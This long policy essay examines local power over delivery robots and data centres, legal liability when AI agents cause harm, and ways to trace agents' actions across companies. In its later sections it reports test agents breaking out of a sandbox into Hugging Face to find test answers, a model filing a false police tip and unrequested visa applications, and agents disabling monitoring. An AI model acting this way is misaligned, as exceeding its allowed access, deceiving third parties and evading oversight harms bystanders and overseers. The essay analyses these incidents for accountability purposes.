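Delivery robots are slower and lighter than cars, but they use the pavement, where some people have no room to go around them. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a road in Pittsburgh when a robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed, leaving her in the road as the traffic lights changed. The University of Pittsburgh paused the robots' trial.

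Cities often have more say over these robots than over cars. Chicago's city council approved the pilot programme that admitted them. In November 2025 Josh Robertson, a resident of Lincoln Park, started a petition to pause the programme until the city published its findings on safety and accessibility and held a public hearing. More than 3,000 people signed. The companies replied that the robots reduce traffic and pollution by replacing short car trips.

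The petition did not stop the citywide programme, but it had an effect in one ward. Daniel La Spata, the alderman for the 1st Ward, surveyed residents on whether to let the robots in. Most respondents were opposed, and in early 2026 he refused to let the programme expand there.

This was a real refusal, made before the robots had become part of daily life, but it was fragile. People who dislike the robots were more likely to answer the survey, and nothing required La Spata to follow its results or a successor to keep to them. A wheelchair user who lives in the 1st Ward may still encounter the robots when commuting to another ward.

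Toronto's council banned delivery robots from pavements and cycle lanes in 2021, after disabled residents had raised concerns. But a state can leave its municipalities little power to keep the robots out, as Pennsylvania did in 2020 when it legalised delivery robots of up to 550 pounds.

### Why data centres are easier to refuse

A data centre needs a large site, a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. It cannot open without permits, and local bodies issue many of them. Snohomish County was therefore able to pause data centres within weeks of its assembly, although nobody there could have paused the models that run in them.

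In August 2025 the council of Tucson, Arizona, voted 7–0 against Project Blue, a data centre planned for 290 acres outside the city. The developer needed the council because it wanted Tucson to annex the land and supply water. After the vote, the developer switched to an air-cooled design and carried on outside the city limits. The refusal led to a design that needs much less water, but residents had asked for the data centre not to be built.

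Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centers, found that such opposition had helped block or delay $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of that sum was for projects that were delayed, not blocked. A developer usually needs only one town to agree. If ten towns have suitable sites and each has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The developer therefore has about an 89% chance of finding a site, even though each town is likely to refuse.

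A software agent doesn't need a site in the town. The agent that cancels a passenger's seat may run in another country and needs no local permit or water supply. Refusing a data centre would not stop such cancellations, because the developer could run the same agent somewhere else.

A town can use its power over a data centre to protect the neighbours, but that power is almost no help in protecting bystanders elsewhere from the agents running inside. The town can ask for money, quieter fans or limits on water use, and a developer in a hurry may agree. But planning law governs land use, so a council would probably lose in court if it refused a permit because it disliked how a company's agents treat airline passengers. The company may not even know which agents its customers will run in the data centre.

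### Should a higher government be able to overrule a town?

Preemption is when a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. The practical case for it is strongest where a service has to cross boundaries. Suppose a robotaxi company wants to serve a metropolitan area of ten towns, and each has an independent 80% chance of accepting it. The chance that all ten accept is about 11%. A few refusals in the middle of the map could ruin the service for people in the towns that wanted it. A data centre developer, by contrast, needs only one site and would go to another town if refused.

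Delay can also lead to deaths and injuries. By the insurance institute's figures, a service driving 10 million miles a year in place of human drivers would prevent about 28 crashes a year, so a town that takes two years to decide may have about 56 more crashes. Local politicians may also have poor reasons to refuse, such as protecting a taxi firm that supports them. And few towns can afford engineers to judge whether a car's software is safe.

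The first argument for local power is consent. People who live on a street bear the noise, the blocked fire engines and the risk to their children, while most of the profit goes elsewhere. A governor's appointees are only weakly accountable to them, since hardly anyone chooses a governor for his views on robotaxis. Local people also notice problems that a state regulator may miss, as San Francisco's firefighters and Austin's school district did.

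Different rules in different places also produce evidence. If one city allows delivery robots on wide pavements and another bans them, both can learn from the results. California's freeway ban shows how one strict regulator can help people elsewhere, although it is a stronger argument for letting states differ than for giving each town a veto.

The state and the town can share the decision. The state is better placed to decide whether a car is safe enough to drive, and the town is better placed to decide what happens on a particular street. A sensible law would let towns keep robotaxis away from schools at certain hours, from trolley tracks and from crowded events, and limit their numbers where they cause jams. Towns would have to give reasons and decide by a deadline, and companies could appeal to the state. Towns could not ban the cars altogether, which will disappoint people who don't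 want them however safe they are. A complete local ban is easier to defend for delivery robots, because it would not interrupt anyone's journey at the town border and the pavement is mostly the town's responsibility.

States and the federal government are having the same argument about AI in general. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding many of them. He told them the draft should leave most state rules on data centre infrastructure in place.

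The case for uniform rules is stronger for AI agents than for self-driving cars. A car can detect which town it is in, but an agent that rebooks a flight may affect people in a dozen places without any data on where they live, so it could hardly follow a separate rule for each town. This supports a single national rule, but only if one exists. If the federal government strikes down state laws before replacing them, a passenger who loses a seat because of the rebooking will have fewer rights than before, and their town had no power to grant any.

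## Who answers in law when an agent does harm?

If an AI agent cancels a passenger's seat, the passenger may have no say in how the agent works, but he can sue if the law makes somebody responsible. A court can order a company to hand over its records and pay damages, which most citizens' assemblies and advisory boards cannot do, but it is difficult to work out whom to sue.

### Why blame goes missing

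The political theorist Dennis Thompson, who named the problem of many hands in 1980, thought government officials remain responsible for what they contributed even when many others were involved, unless they acted under compulsion or had a good reason for not knowing what would follow.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody it is fair to blame for a learning machine's actions, a problem he called the responsibility gap. People are usually responsible only for what they can control, and nobody who makes or runs such a machine can fully predict what it will do. Matthias thought society would have to live with the gap or give up the machines.

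The anthropologist Madeleine Elish observed that, in practice, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over the machine. She called this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Police said the driver's phone had been streaming a television show, so she was partly to blame, but Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

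Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions could create more such cases. A moderator who must approve 300 posts an hour has 12 seconds for each, and she will be listed as the approver of every mistake.

The best reply to Matthias is that the gap comes from our choice of legal rules, not from the machines themselves. Dogs aren't fully predictable either, but in many American states the owner is liable for a bite even if the dog has never bitten anyone before. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) rejects what he calls "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is too disruptive for existing law. He thinks tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation, needs only a few adjustments.

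*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how a group at Harvard compares AI systems to animals. The group borrows from medieval English law, which treated animals differently according to how dangerous they were and whether they had an owner. A city's chatbot is like a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for its mistakes. Software that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. A freely copied model is like a fox, which people mostly tolerate. A dangerous system that has no owner is like a wolf, which medieval England exterminated. Under this scheme, MJ Rathbun was a dog because somebody was running it, but it looked like a wolf to Scott Shambaugh because he could not find the owner.

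Changing the rules solves the problem of compensation better than the problem of guilt. A court can order a blameless company to pay, but criminal law usually punishes people only for what they intended or knowingly risked. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent. It also cites Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston and fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be liable.

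### One false accusation

Suppose a review website lets homeowners use an AI agent to research builders and post reviews. The website is the operator, the homeowner is the user, and an AI company developed the model. A homeowner whose roofer, Elena, has missed two appointments asks the agent to look into her and post a review. The agent confuses Elena with someone who has the same name and writes that she was convicted of stealing deposits from pensioners. Her customers cancel $40,000 of work.

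Elena's most obvious claim in an American court is defamation. She must show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact about her and was at least negligent in doing so. If she were a public figure, she would have to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is very difficult when no human read the review before it appeared. Opinions don't count as statements of fact, so Shambaugh would have had trouble suing over the parts of MJ Rathbun's attack that speculated about his motives.

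| Whom Elena sues | What she must show | Where the claim weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The homeowner | She was careless in using the agent | She asked a reasonable question and never saw the review |
| The website, for its own negligence | It skipped a check that a careful company would have made | It may claim the legal protection that websites have for their users' posts |
| The website, as the agent's employer or principal | The agent did wrong while doing the website's work | The agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be an employee or commit a legal wrong |
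| The AI company, for negligence | A careful developer would have done more | The evidence is inside the company, and the website decided to publish without a check |
| The AI company, for a defective product | The model or its design was defective | The harm came from words, and she lost money and reputation, not her health |

Negligence is her best claim against the website. American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 accusations a year, two of them are false, and each false one costs somebody $40,000, for an expected harm of $80,000 a year. If a person could check every accusation for $10 each and catch 90% of the false ones, the website could spend $10,000 to prevent $72,000 of harm, so skipping the checks would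 be careless under the formula.

Courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and language models are well known to invent things. This weakens the website's defence that it could not have foreseen this particular mistake. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how an agent running a vending machine at *The Wall Street Journal* gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anyone could have predicted that the agent would make a bad purchase, even if nobody would have predicted live fish.

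A better defence is Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, which normally includes customer reviews. But the website's own agent generated this accusation in response to a homeowner's question, so Elena can argue that the website wrote it. Courts have not settled how the law applies to text from a company's own AI.

The AI company is harder to hold liable. In 2023 ChatGPT gave a journalist the false information that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in 2025. It found that the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and had quickly realised the claim was untrue, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any loss. Elena has a stronger case on two of these points because readers of her review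 saw no warning and she lost work. She would still have to prove that a careful developer would have done more.

### An employee, an agent or a product?

Employers pay for wrongs that their staff commit at work, even when the employers themselves were not careless. If a human researcher at the website had negligently written the review, Elena would not need to prove that the managers were at fault. She loses this advantage because software wrote the review. Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, proposed in 2023 that a company should answer for an algorithm as it does for an employee when it controls the algorithm and benefits from it. The website would probably have to pay under that test.

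Agency law deals with people who act for others, but the standard American summary of that law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. This often helps victims. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own bad advice, and made the airline pay a customer about C$800. Elena's case is less simple because two parties were using the tool. The homeowner gave the agent its task, and the website decided that it could publish.

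The developer also shapes what an agent does, through training and settings that the user never sees. For example, a developer could configure a shopping agent to favour stores that share revenue with it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that Christina Lee calls such companies "shadow principals". Lee argues that they fall outside the existing categories of agency law, so courts have no clear basis for giving them duties to users or third parties.

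Product liability would not always require Elena to prove that the developer was careless, but she would need to show a defect. American courts have been reluctant to treat words as products. In 1991 an appeals court held that a publisher was not liable to two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on its encyclopedia of mushrooms, because the ideas in a book are not a product. More recently, UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that in *Garcia v. Character.AI* a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, distinguishing the app's design from the ideas it expressed. Elena should therefore base her claim on a design that lets the agent post accusations without confirming whom they concern, rather than on the sentence it wrote.

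Herbosch would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This could help victims, who would need to show only that the product departed from what its maker intended. For a design defect, they often have to show that a better design was available. He also thinks courts can handle uncertainty about causes as they do in medical cases where it is unclear whether proper treatment would have saved the patient.

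Product liability mostly covers injury and damaged property. A proposed US Senate bill would extend it to reputational and financial harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Under the bill, a claimant would not have to prove that a better design existed if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

### What California's AB 316 changes

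California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Elena sued in California, neither the website nor the AI company could defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

The law creates no new right to sue, so Elena must still prove every part of her claim. Defendants can also present evidence about causation, what they could foresee, and other people's share of the fault. The website could say that it had no way to anticipate the mistake, which is close to the banned argument that the agent acted on its own. Judges will have to decide how to tell the two apart.

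AB 316 also does not settle how a developer, an operator and a user should divide the damages. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, has a similar ban and would let Elena collect the whole sum from either company. The two companies would then divide it according to how much each contributed to the harm. The bill would also void contracts that shift an advanced AI developer's liability to its business customers. That would help the website, which has little power to negotiate with a large AI company.

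### What changes in Europe on 9 December

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after that date. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, unless it is free and open-source and not supplied commercially. A manufacturer can be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to provide a safety update, while it still controls the product. The update rules suit agents well because agents change after a customer starts using them.

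The directive also helps victims who cannot inspect the software. A victim who shows that their claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

None of this would help Elena much if she lived in the EU. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of personal data, but not a ruined reputation or a cancelled contract. She could use national defamation law or the EU's data protection rules, which require personal data to be accurate and allow compensation for distress. In 2025 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, complained to his data protection authority under those rules after ChatGPT generated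 a false claim that he had murdered two of his children.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after agents caused harm during tests. The Product Liability Directive is poorly suited to those cases because a company is not liable for a product it has not put on the market or into service.

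The EU's AI Act requires companies to take precautions before harm occurs, and regulators can fine them, but it does not give victims compensation. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which must be accurate, robust and open to human oversight. An agent's intended use determines whether it is high-risk. Hiring and school admissions, for example, are high-risk uses, but reviewing roofers probably isn't.

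*Regulating AI Agents* explains that the developer of an agent that can do almost anything could try to avoid the high-risk category by declaring that nobody should use the agent for hiring. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would limit this tactic by counting a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

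An operator who turns a general-purpose agent into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documents, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent in that way. The rule helps operators get the information they need, but it also gives providers a reason to prohibit such adaptations.

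Accuracy is also a difficult standard. Engineers can check an X-ray program's readings against correct answers, but an agent that allocates scarce housing has to balance need, fairness and local priorities, so its decisions may have no single correct answer.

In June 2026 the EU delayed the duties for high-risk AI until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay also weakens the new product liability rules, under which a court presumes a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm. For at least a year, people harmed by high-risk agents will have fewer such requirements to rely on.

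### The American bet on lawsuits

The White House wants to use lawsuits for much of the oversight that Europe gives to regulators. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" and said this was the best way to guarantee safety. In October 2026, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing.

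A good argument for relying on liability is that it gives companies a financial reason to find risks before they release a system, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out. A regulator has to guess which precautions are worthwhile, while a company that pays for the harm can work that out for itself. But the threat of a lawsuit works only if victims can win, and Weil argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) that they often cannot. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) finds the gaps in the law especially large for model developers.

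The policy also conflicts with the administration's campaign against state AI laws. Most American claims for negligence, defamation and defective products arise under state law. If the administration wants lawsuits to discipline AI companies, it has reason to let laws like AB 316 stand.

Members of Congress have proposed ways to fill the gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. That would help people like Elena, who have no contract with anyone involved.

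The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Nobody intended the accusation against Elena, so she could presumably sue the AI company without showing what it did wrong. The developer can usually afford to pay and can fix the fault for every website at once. But a website that expects the developer to pay has less reason to check its own reviews, so the law should let the developer recover part of the money from a careless operator.

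The draft would not override stronger state laws. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it has only one Republican supporter.

### Strict liability, insurance or legal status?

Strict liability makes somebody pay for harm without proof of carelessness. In the earlier example, the website checks its agent's accusations and catches 90% of the false ones. The rest still cause $8,000 of harm a year, or $8 per accusation. Under negligence, the roofers bear that loss because the website took reasonable care, whereas strict liability makes the website pay. If the website earns only $5 from each accusation, it will then stop making them or find a better check, which it has no reason to do under negligence.

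The main objection to strict liability is that companies may give up useful activities. Suppose each accusation also saves other homeowners an average of $30 by warning them about real cheats. The website receives none of that money, so strict liability may lead it to drop a service that does far more good than harm. Herbosch thinks AI differs from ordinary products partly because its benefits often go to people who do not pay for it. This is a good reason for caution about strict liability for agents that detect diseases or software bugs, but a weaker one for agents that mostly save their operators money.

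Strict liability also has to fall on the right party. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risks of using AI. A developer knows much more about its model than a roofer or a local review site. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) therefore places strict liability on the developers of the most advanced models, and bars them from using forced arbitration or waivers to keep victims out of court.

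Some defendants will escape liability under any legal standard. Weil (2024) notes in *The Limits of Liability* that many governments are immune from lawsuits by default, and that officials respond more to political pressure than to damages. A county whose agent wrongly refuses a permit may therefore need an appeals process more than a liability rule.

Some harms are too large for anyone to pay for. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil gives the example of an AI that kills a million people, a harm that no plausible insurance policy would cover. He has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. If one in 1,000 such accidents would cause $50 billion of harm that nobody could pay for, under his proposal the company should pay an extra $50 million for each accident. However, courts have no reliable way to estimate that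 probability.

Compulsory insurance helps when the only obstacle is that the defendant can't pay. Most places require drivers to have it, so an injured pedestrian can collect even if the driver has no savings. Insurers of AI agents would also charge careless operators more, and could refuse to cover an agent that publishes without a check. But they have little experience to base their prices on. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, describes them as entering uncharted territory. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

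Agents that share a model can also fail together. Suppose 10,000 operators each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $200,000 of harm in a year. An insurer would expect ten claims a year, totaling $2 million, and could cover them by charging each operator $300 a year. If a faulty update to the shared model caused 500 of the operators' agents to each do $200,000 of harm at once, the claims would total $100 million, or about 33 years of premiums. Government backing could cover such a loss, but taxpayers would then pay for the developer's mistake.

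Operators like the one behind MJ Rathbun might not buy insurance, so the rule would work only if someone else had to enforce it, such as the company that supplies the model or the computer it runs on. A deposit that the operator loses if its agent does harm (covered in a later section) has the same weakness.

Giving agents legal status could, in theory, provide one obvious defendant. Maritime law offers a partial precedent, since in some cases a person with a claim can sue the ship itself and have a court sell it. That works because a ship is valuable and hard to copy. A copy of an agent is worth almost nothing, so its owner could let a court take it and start another. Legal status would therefore mostly protect the companies behind the agent, unless the law required each agent to hold enough money to pay for likely harm. Even then, the money would be what compensated victims, and insurance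 could provide it without making the agent a legal person.

A more promising idea is to give agents legal duties without making them persons. The Regulatory Review describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for "Law-Following AIs", which would refuse to break the law even to advance their users' goals. Without such duties, a court might have to ask whether an agent's conduct would have been illegal for a human. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues that this comparison will become strained because agents can do things no human can, such as erase their own memory. In Elena's case, the law could forbid agents to publish an accusation of crime without confirming the person's identity. She would then have to prove only that the agent broke the rule. But the duty would do little for her unless the law also specified whether the website or the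 developer had to pay.

### Can a community sue?

Courts are designed to hear claims from people like Elena, who can point to a loss of their own. If the agent had falsely accused 3,000 roofers, they might be able to bring a class action, in which a few people sue for everyone with a similar claim. Many companies' terms of service prevent class actions, but bystanders never accepted those terms.

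In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled on a similar mass accusation. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their names resembled names on a government list. Only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses could claim damages in federal court for the false labels. The court found that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, although their files also contained false labels. If a defective agent adds false information to thousands of people's records, they can therefore have no right to sue in federal court until someone else receives that information.

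Suing is harder still when the harm is to a group. If the agent had written that the town's roofers are all thieves, probably none of them could sue, because defamation law usually requires a statement that readers would connect to a particular person. If 20 volunteer Wikipedia editors each spend five hours cleaning up after an agent, the community loses 100 hours, but nobody has lost wages to claim for. The Wikimedia Foundation would have a better claim because it owns the servers. Under California law, it would generally have to show that the agent had damaged or impaired them, and a partial outage would help to show this.

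Public officials can sometimes sue on a community's behalf. The AI LEAD Act is a bill that would apply product liability to AI. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, both state attorneys general and private parties could sue developers under it. An attorney general can sue even when no victim can afford a lawyer, but chooses which cases to bring, and any money recovered may go to the state. EU countries must let approved consumer groups sue on consumers' behalf under many EU laws, including the one on defective products. People may not count as consumers if the agent that harmed them sold them nothing.

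A law could instead set fixed damages for each breach, as Oakland's surveillance ordinance does for people the city has unlawfully watched. Nobody would then have to work out what a volunteer's time is worth, but somebody would have to receive the money on the community's behalf. The Wikimedia Foundation could do that for Wikipedia. Wheelchair users on a street full of delivery robots would first have to set up an organisation and agree on who runs it.

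## How can an action be traced across sites and companies?

People harmed by an agent cannot use their right to damages unless they can find out whose agent it was. Traceability is the ability to connect an agent's action to the people and companies behind it. Two incidents in July 2026 show that tracing an action can take a long time, even when one company built the model, ran the agent and kept the records.

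### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including one it did not plan to release. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they obtained limited private data there and that no human directed them to do it.

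Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected their agents to the attack the next day. By the end of 21 July, they had told Hugging Face and the public. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent get forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant.

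Outsiders then had to ask for the details. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted OpenAI to publish them and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026) and published it on 26 August. Fifteen state attorneys general had meanwhile told the company to preserve its records (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). California's law on the most advanced AI models did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

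California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. But Bonta alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and withheld the full set of incidents it knew about, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

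Anirudh Dinesh, in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, blames the case on a series of poor human decisions. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test, and the agents got in partly by using login details that someone had accidentally left on the public internet. Dinesh thinks talk of agents that "go rogue" makes ordinary engineering failures sound beyond human understanding. The missed warning in May supports this view. But carelessness doesn't explain why the agents carried on after one of them had generated text describing the attack as arguably unauthorised, so the model may also be hard to control.

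P.A. Lopez, founder of the AI Rights Institute, points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (2026) that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. If an agent had no identifiable owner, there would be nobody to sue.

Dinesh and Lopez can both be right. If human decisions caused the break-in, someone still has to establish whose decisions they were. Hugging Face apparently found out only because OpenAI recognised the agents as its own and told it.

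### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, two days after Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a Philadelphia police web page about an unsolved murder. It had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model used the page's tip form to report having seen "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

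The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found the tip in its logs on 28 September. If that date is right, the company took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

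Another late discovery involved visa applications. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a test model had submitted 19 applications in August and one in May. The department had not processed any of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world effects of such cases as minimal.

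Anthropic had records of what its models did, but it had to know what to look for in them. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of Claude getting into other organisations' systems. That search missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and the first stage flagged 9.2 million. Reading those at a minute each would take one person about 77 working years, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The larger search found no other cases as serious as the first four.

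The police also had a record from the first night. If the form had been labeled as filled in by an Anthropic test agent, they could have complained the next morning.

### When three companies share a job

In both cases, one company's files contained a full record of what happened. This is less likely when agents pass work to one another. Anita Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in June 2026, argues that current liability rules assume a single agent, while developers are already building systems in which one agent assigns tasks to agents from different companies.

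Suppose a property manager asks company X's agent to deal with a leak in flat 12, whose tenant is away until Monday. X's agent passes the job to company Y's scheduling agent, which calls company Z's agent to book a plumber. Z's agent arranges to shut off the whole building's water on Saturday because, according to its instructions, the tenants are away until Monday. Daniel, who lives upstairs and needs running water for dialysis, is at home and ends up in hospital.

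Somewhere in the chain, one tenant's absence was misreported as an empty building. No human chose Y or Z for the job, and the property manager may never have heard of either. Daniel's lawyer gets a court order for all three companies' records.

| Company | What its records contain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| X | The manager's request, and a reply that the repair will happen on Saturday | The message that X's agent sent to Y's |
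| Y | A booking with Z, and a bill | The message from X's agent, and the one that Y's agent sent to Z's |
| Z | An order to fix a leak in an empty building | Any sign of who first called the building empty |

Z can argue that its agent followed a reasonable instruction. X's agent may have written "tenants" by mistake, or Y's agent may have changed the word when it passed the message on. The records don't show which happened. If Daniel loses $90,000, a court has no evidence for deciding whether X or Y should pay most of it, or how much Z should have checked.

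Srinivasan explains why the usual legal rules don't fit. The law on defective components assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but X's agent picked Y's agent while it was working. Employers are responsible for work they authorised, but nobody at X authorised what Z's agent did. Rules for harm with several causes would fit better, but they require evidence of what each company contributed. California's AB 316 bars all three companies from blaming the AI's autonomy, but they can still blame one another.

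California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 1948. A pellet had hit a man in the eye while he was out shooting with two others. Both had fired carelessly in his direction, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. The court held both liable unless one of them could prove his innocence. Daniel could ask a court to treat X and Y the same way, but both hunters had been careless, whereas either X or Y may have done nothing wrong.

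### Identifiers, signatures and a name at the end

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record at every handover, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Such records depend on a reliable way to tell agents apart. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each running copy of a system, down to a single chat session, much as a registration number identifies one particular Boeing 747. An investigator could use it to find out whom to question or ask to shut the agent down. Their later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), adds ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person, report incidents and undo actions.

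An identifier should also show what the agent is allowed to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) adapts the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. The agent would carry three credentials: one for the user, one for itself, and one that states what the user has allowed it to do. A plumbing firm could then see that the agent may book a repair but may not shut off a building's water.

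Digital signatures would make the handover records hard to alter undetected. X's agent would sign each message with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with a matching public key. If somebody changed "tenant" to "tenants", the check would fail. Y's agent would sign a receipt, and both companies would keep copies. The court could then compare the message Y received with the one Y sent, and see whose agent made the change. Signatures would not show whether a message was true, because every signature in the chain would still be valid if the property manager had wrongly told X that the building was empty.

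Keeping a copy of the records at another company also matters, because an agent that can tamper with its operator's records will find it harder to change that copy. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

The trail has to end with a person or company that takes complaints, has to answer them and can stop the agent. For chains like Daniel's, one of Srinivasan's suggestions is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. Daniel could then sue X alone. X would also have a good reason to refuse agents that don't sign their messages, which might improve record-keeping faster than inspections would.

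Victims also need someone to tell them what happened. EU data protection law gives organisations 72 hours from discovering a data breach to notify the regulator. Under a similar deadline, Philadelphia's police would have learned of the incident about six days sooner, but the deadline would not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic noticed. The White House's instruction to report incidents named no penalties, according to Aydogan.

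These measures work best on agents that make mistakes without trying to hide. A label would have exposed the Philadelphia tip immediately. At Hugging Face, the agents used other people's login details, so the first clues would have pointed to the owners of those accounts. An intruder has no reason to show its identifier, although a site that admitted only registered agents would be harder to enter through its normal access routes.

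### Standards without a requirement to use them

Engineers have already built some parts of a tracing system. Srinivasan lists the OpenTelemetry project's common format for recording agents' actions and two widely used protocols, Google's A2A and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, that agents use to communicate with each other and with outside tools. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, is working on how agents identify and find each other.

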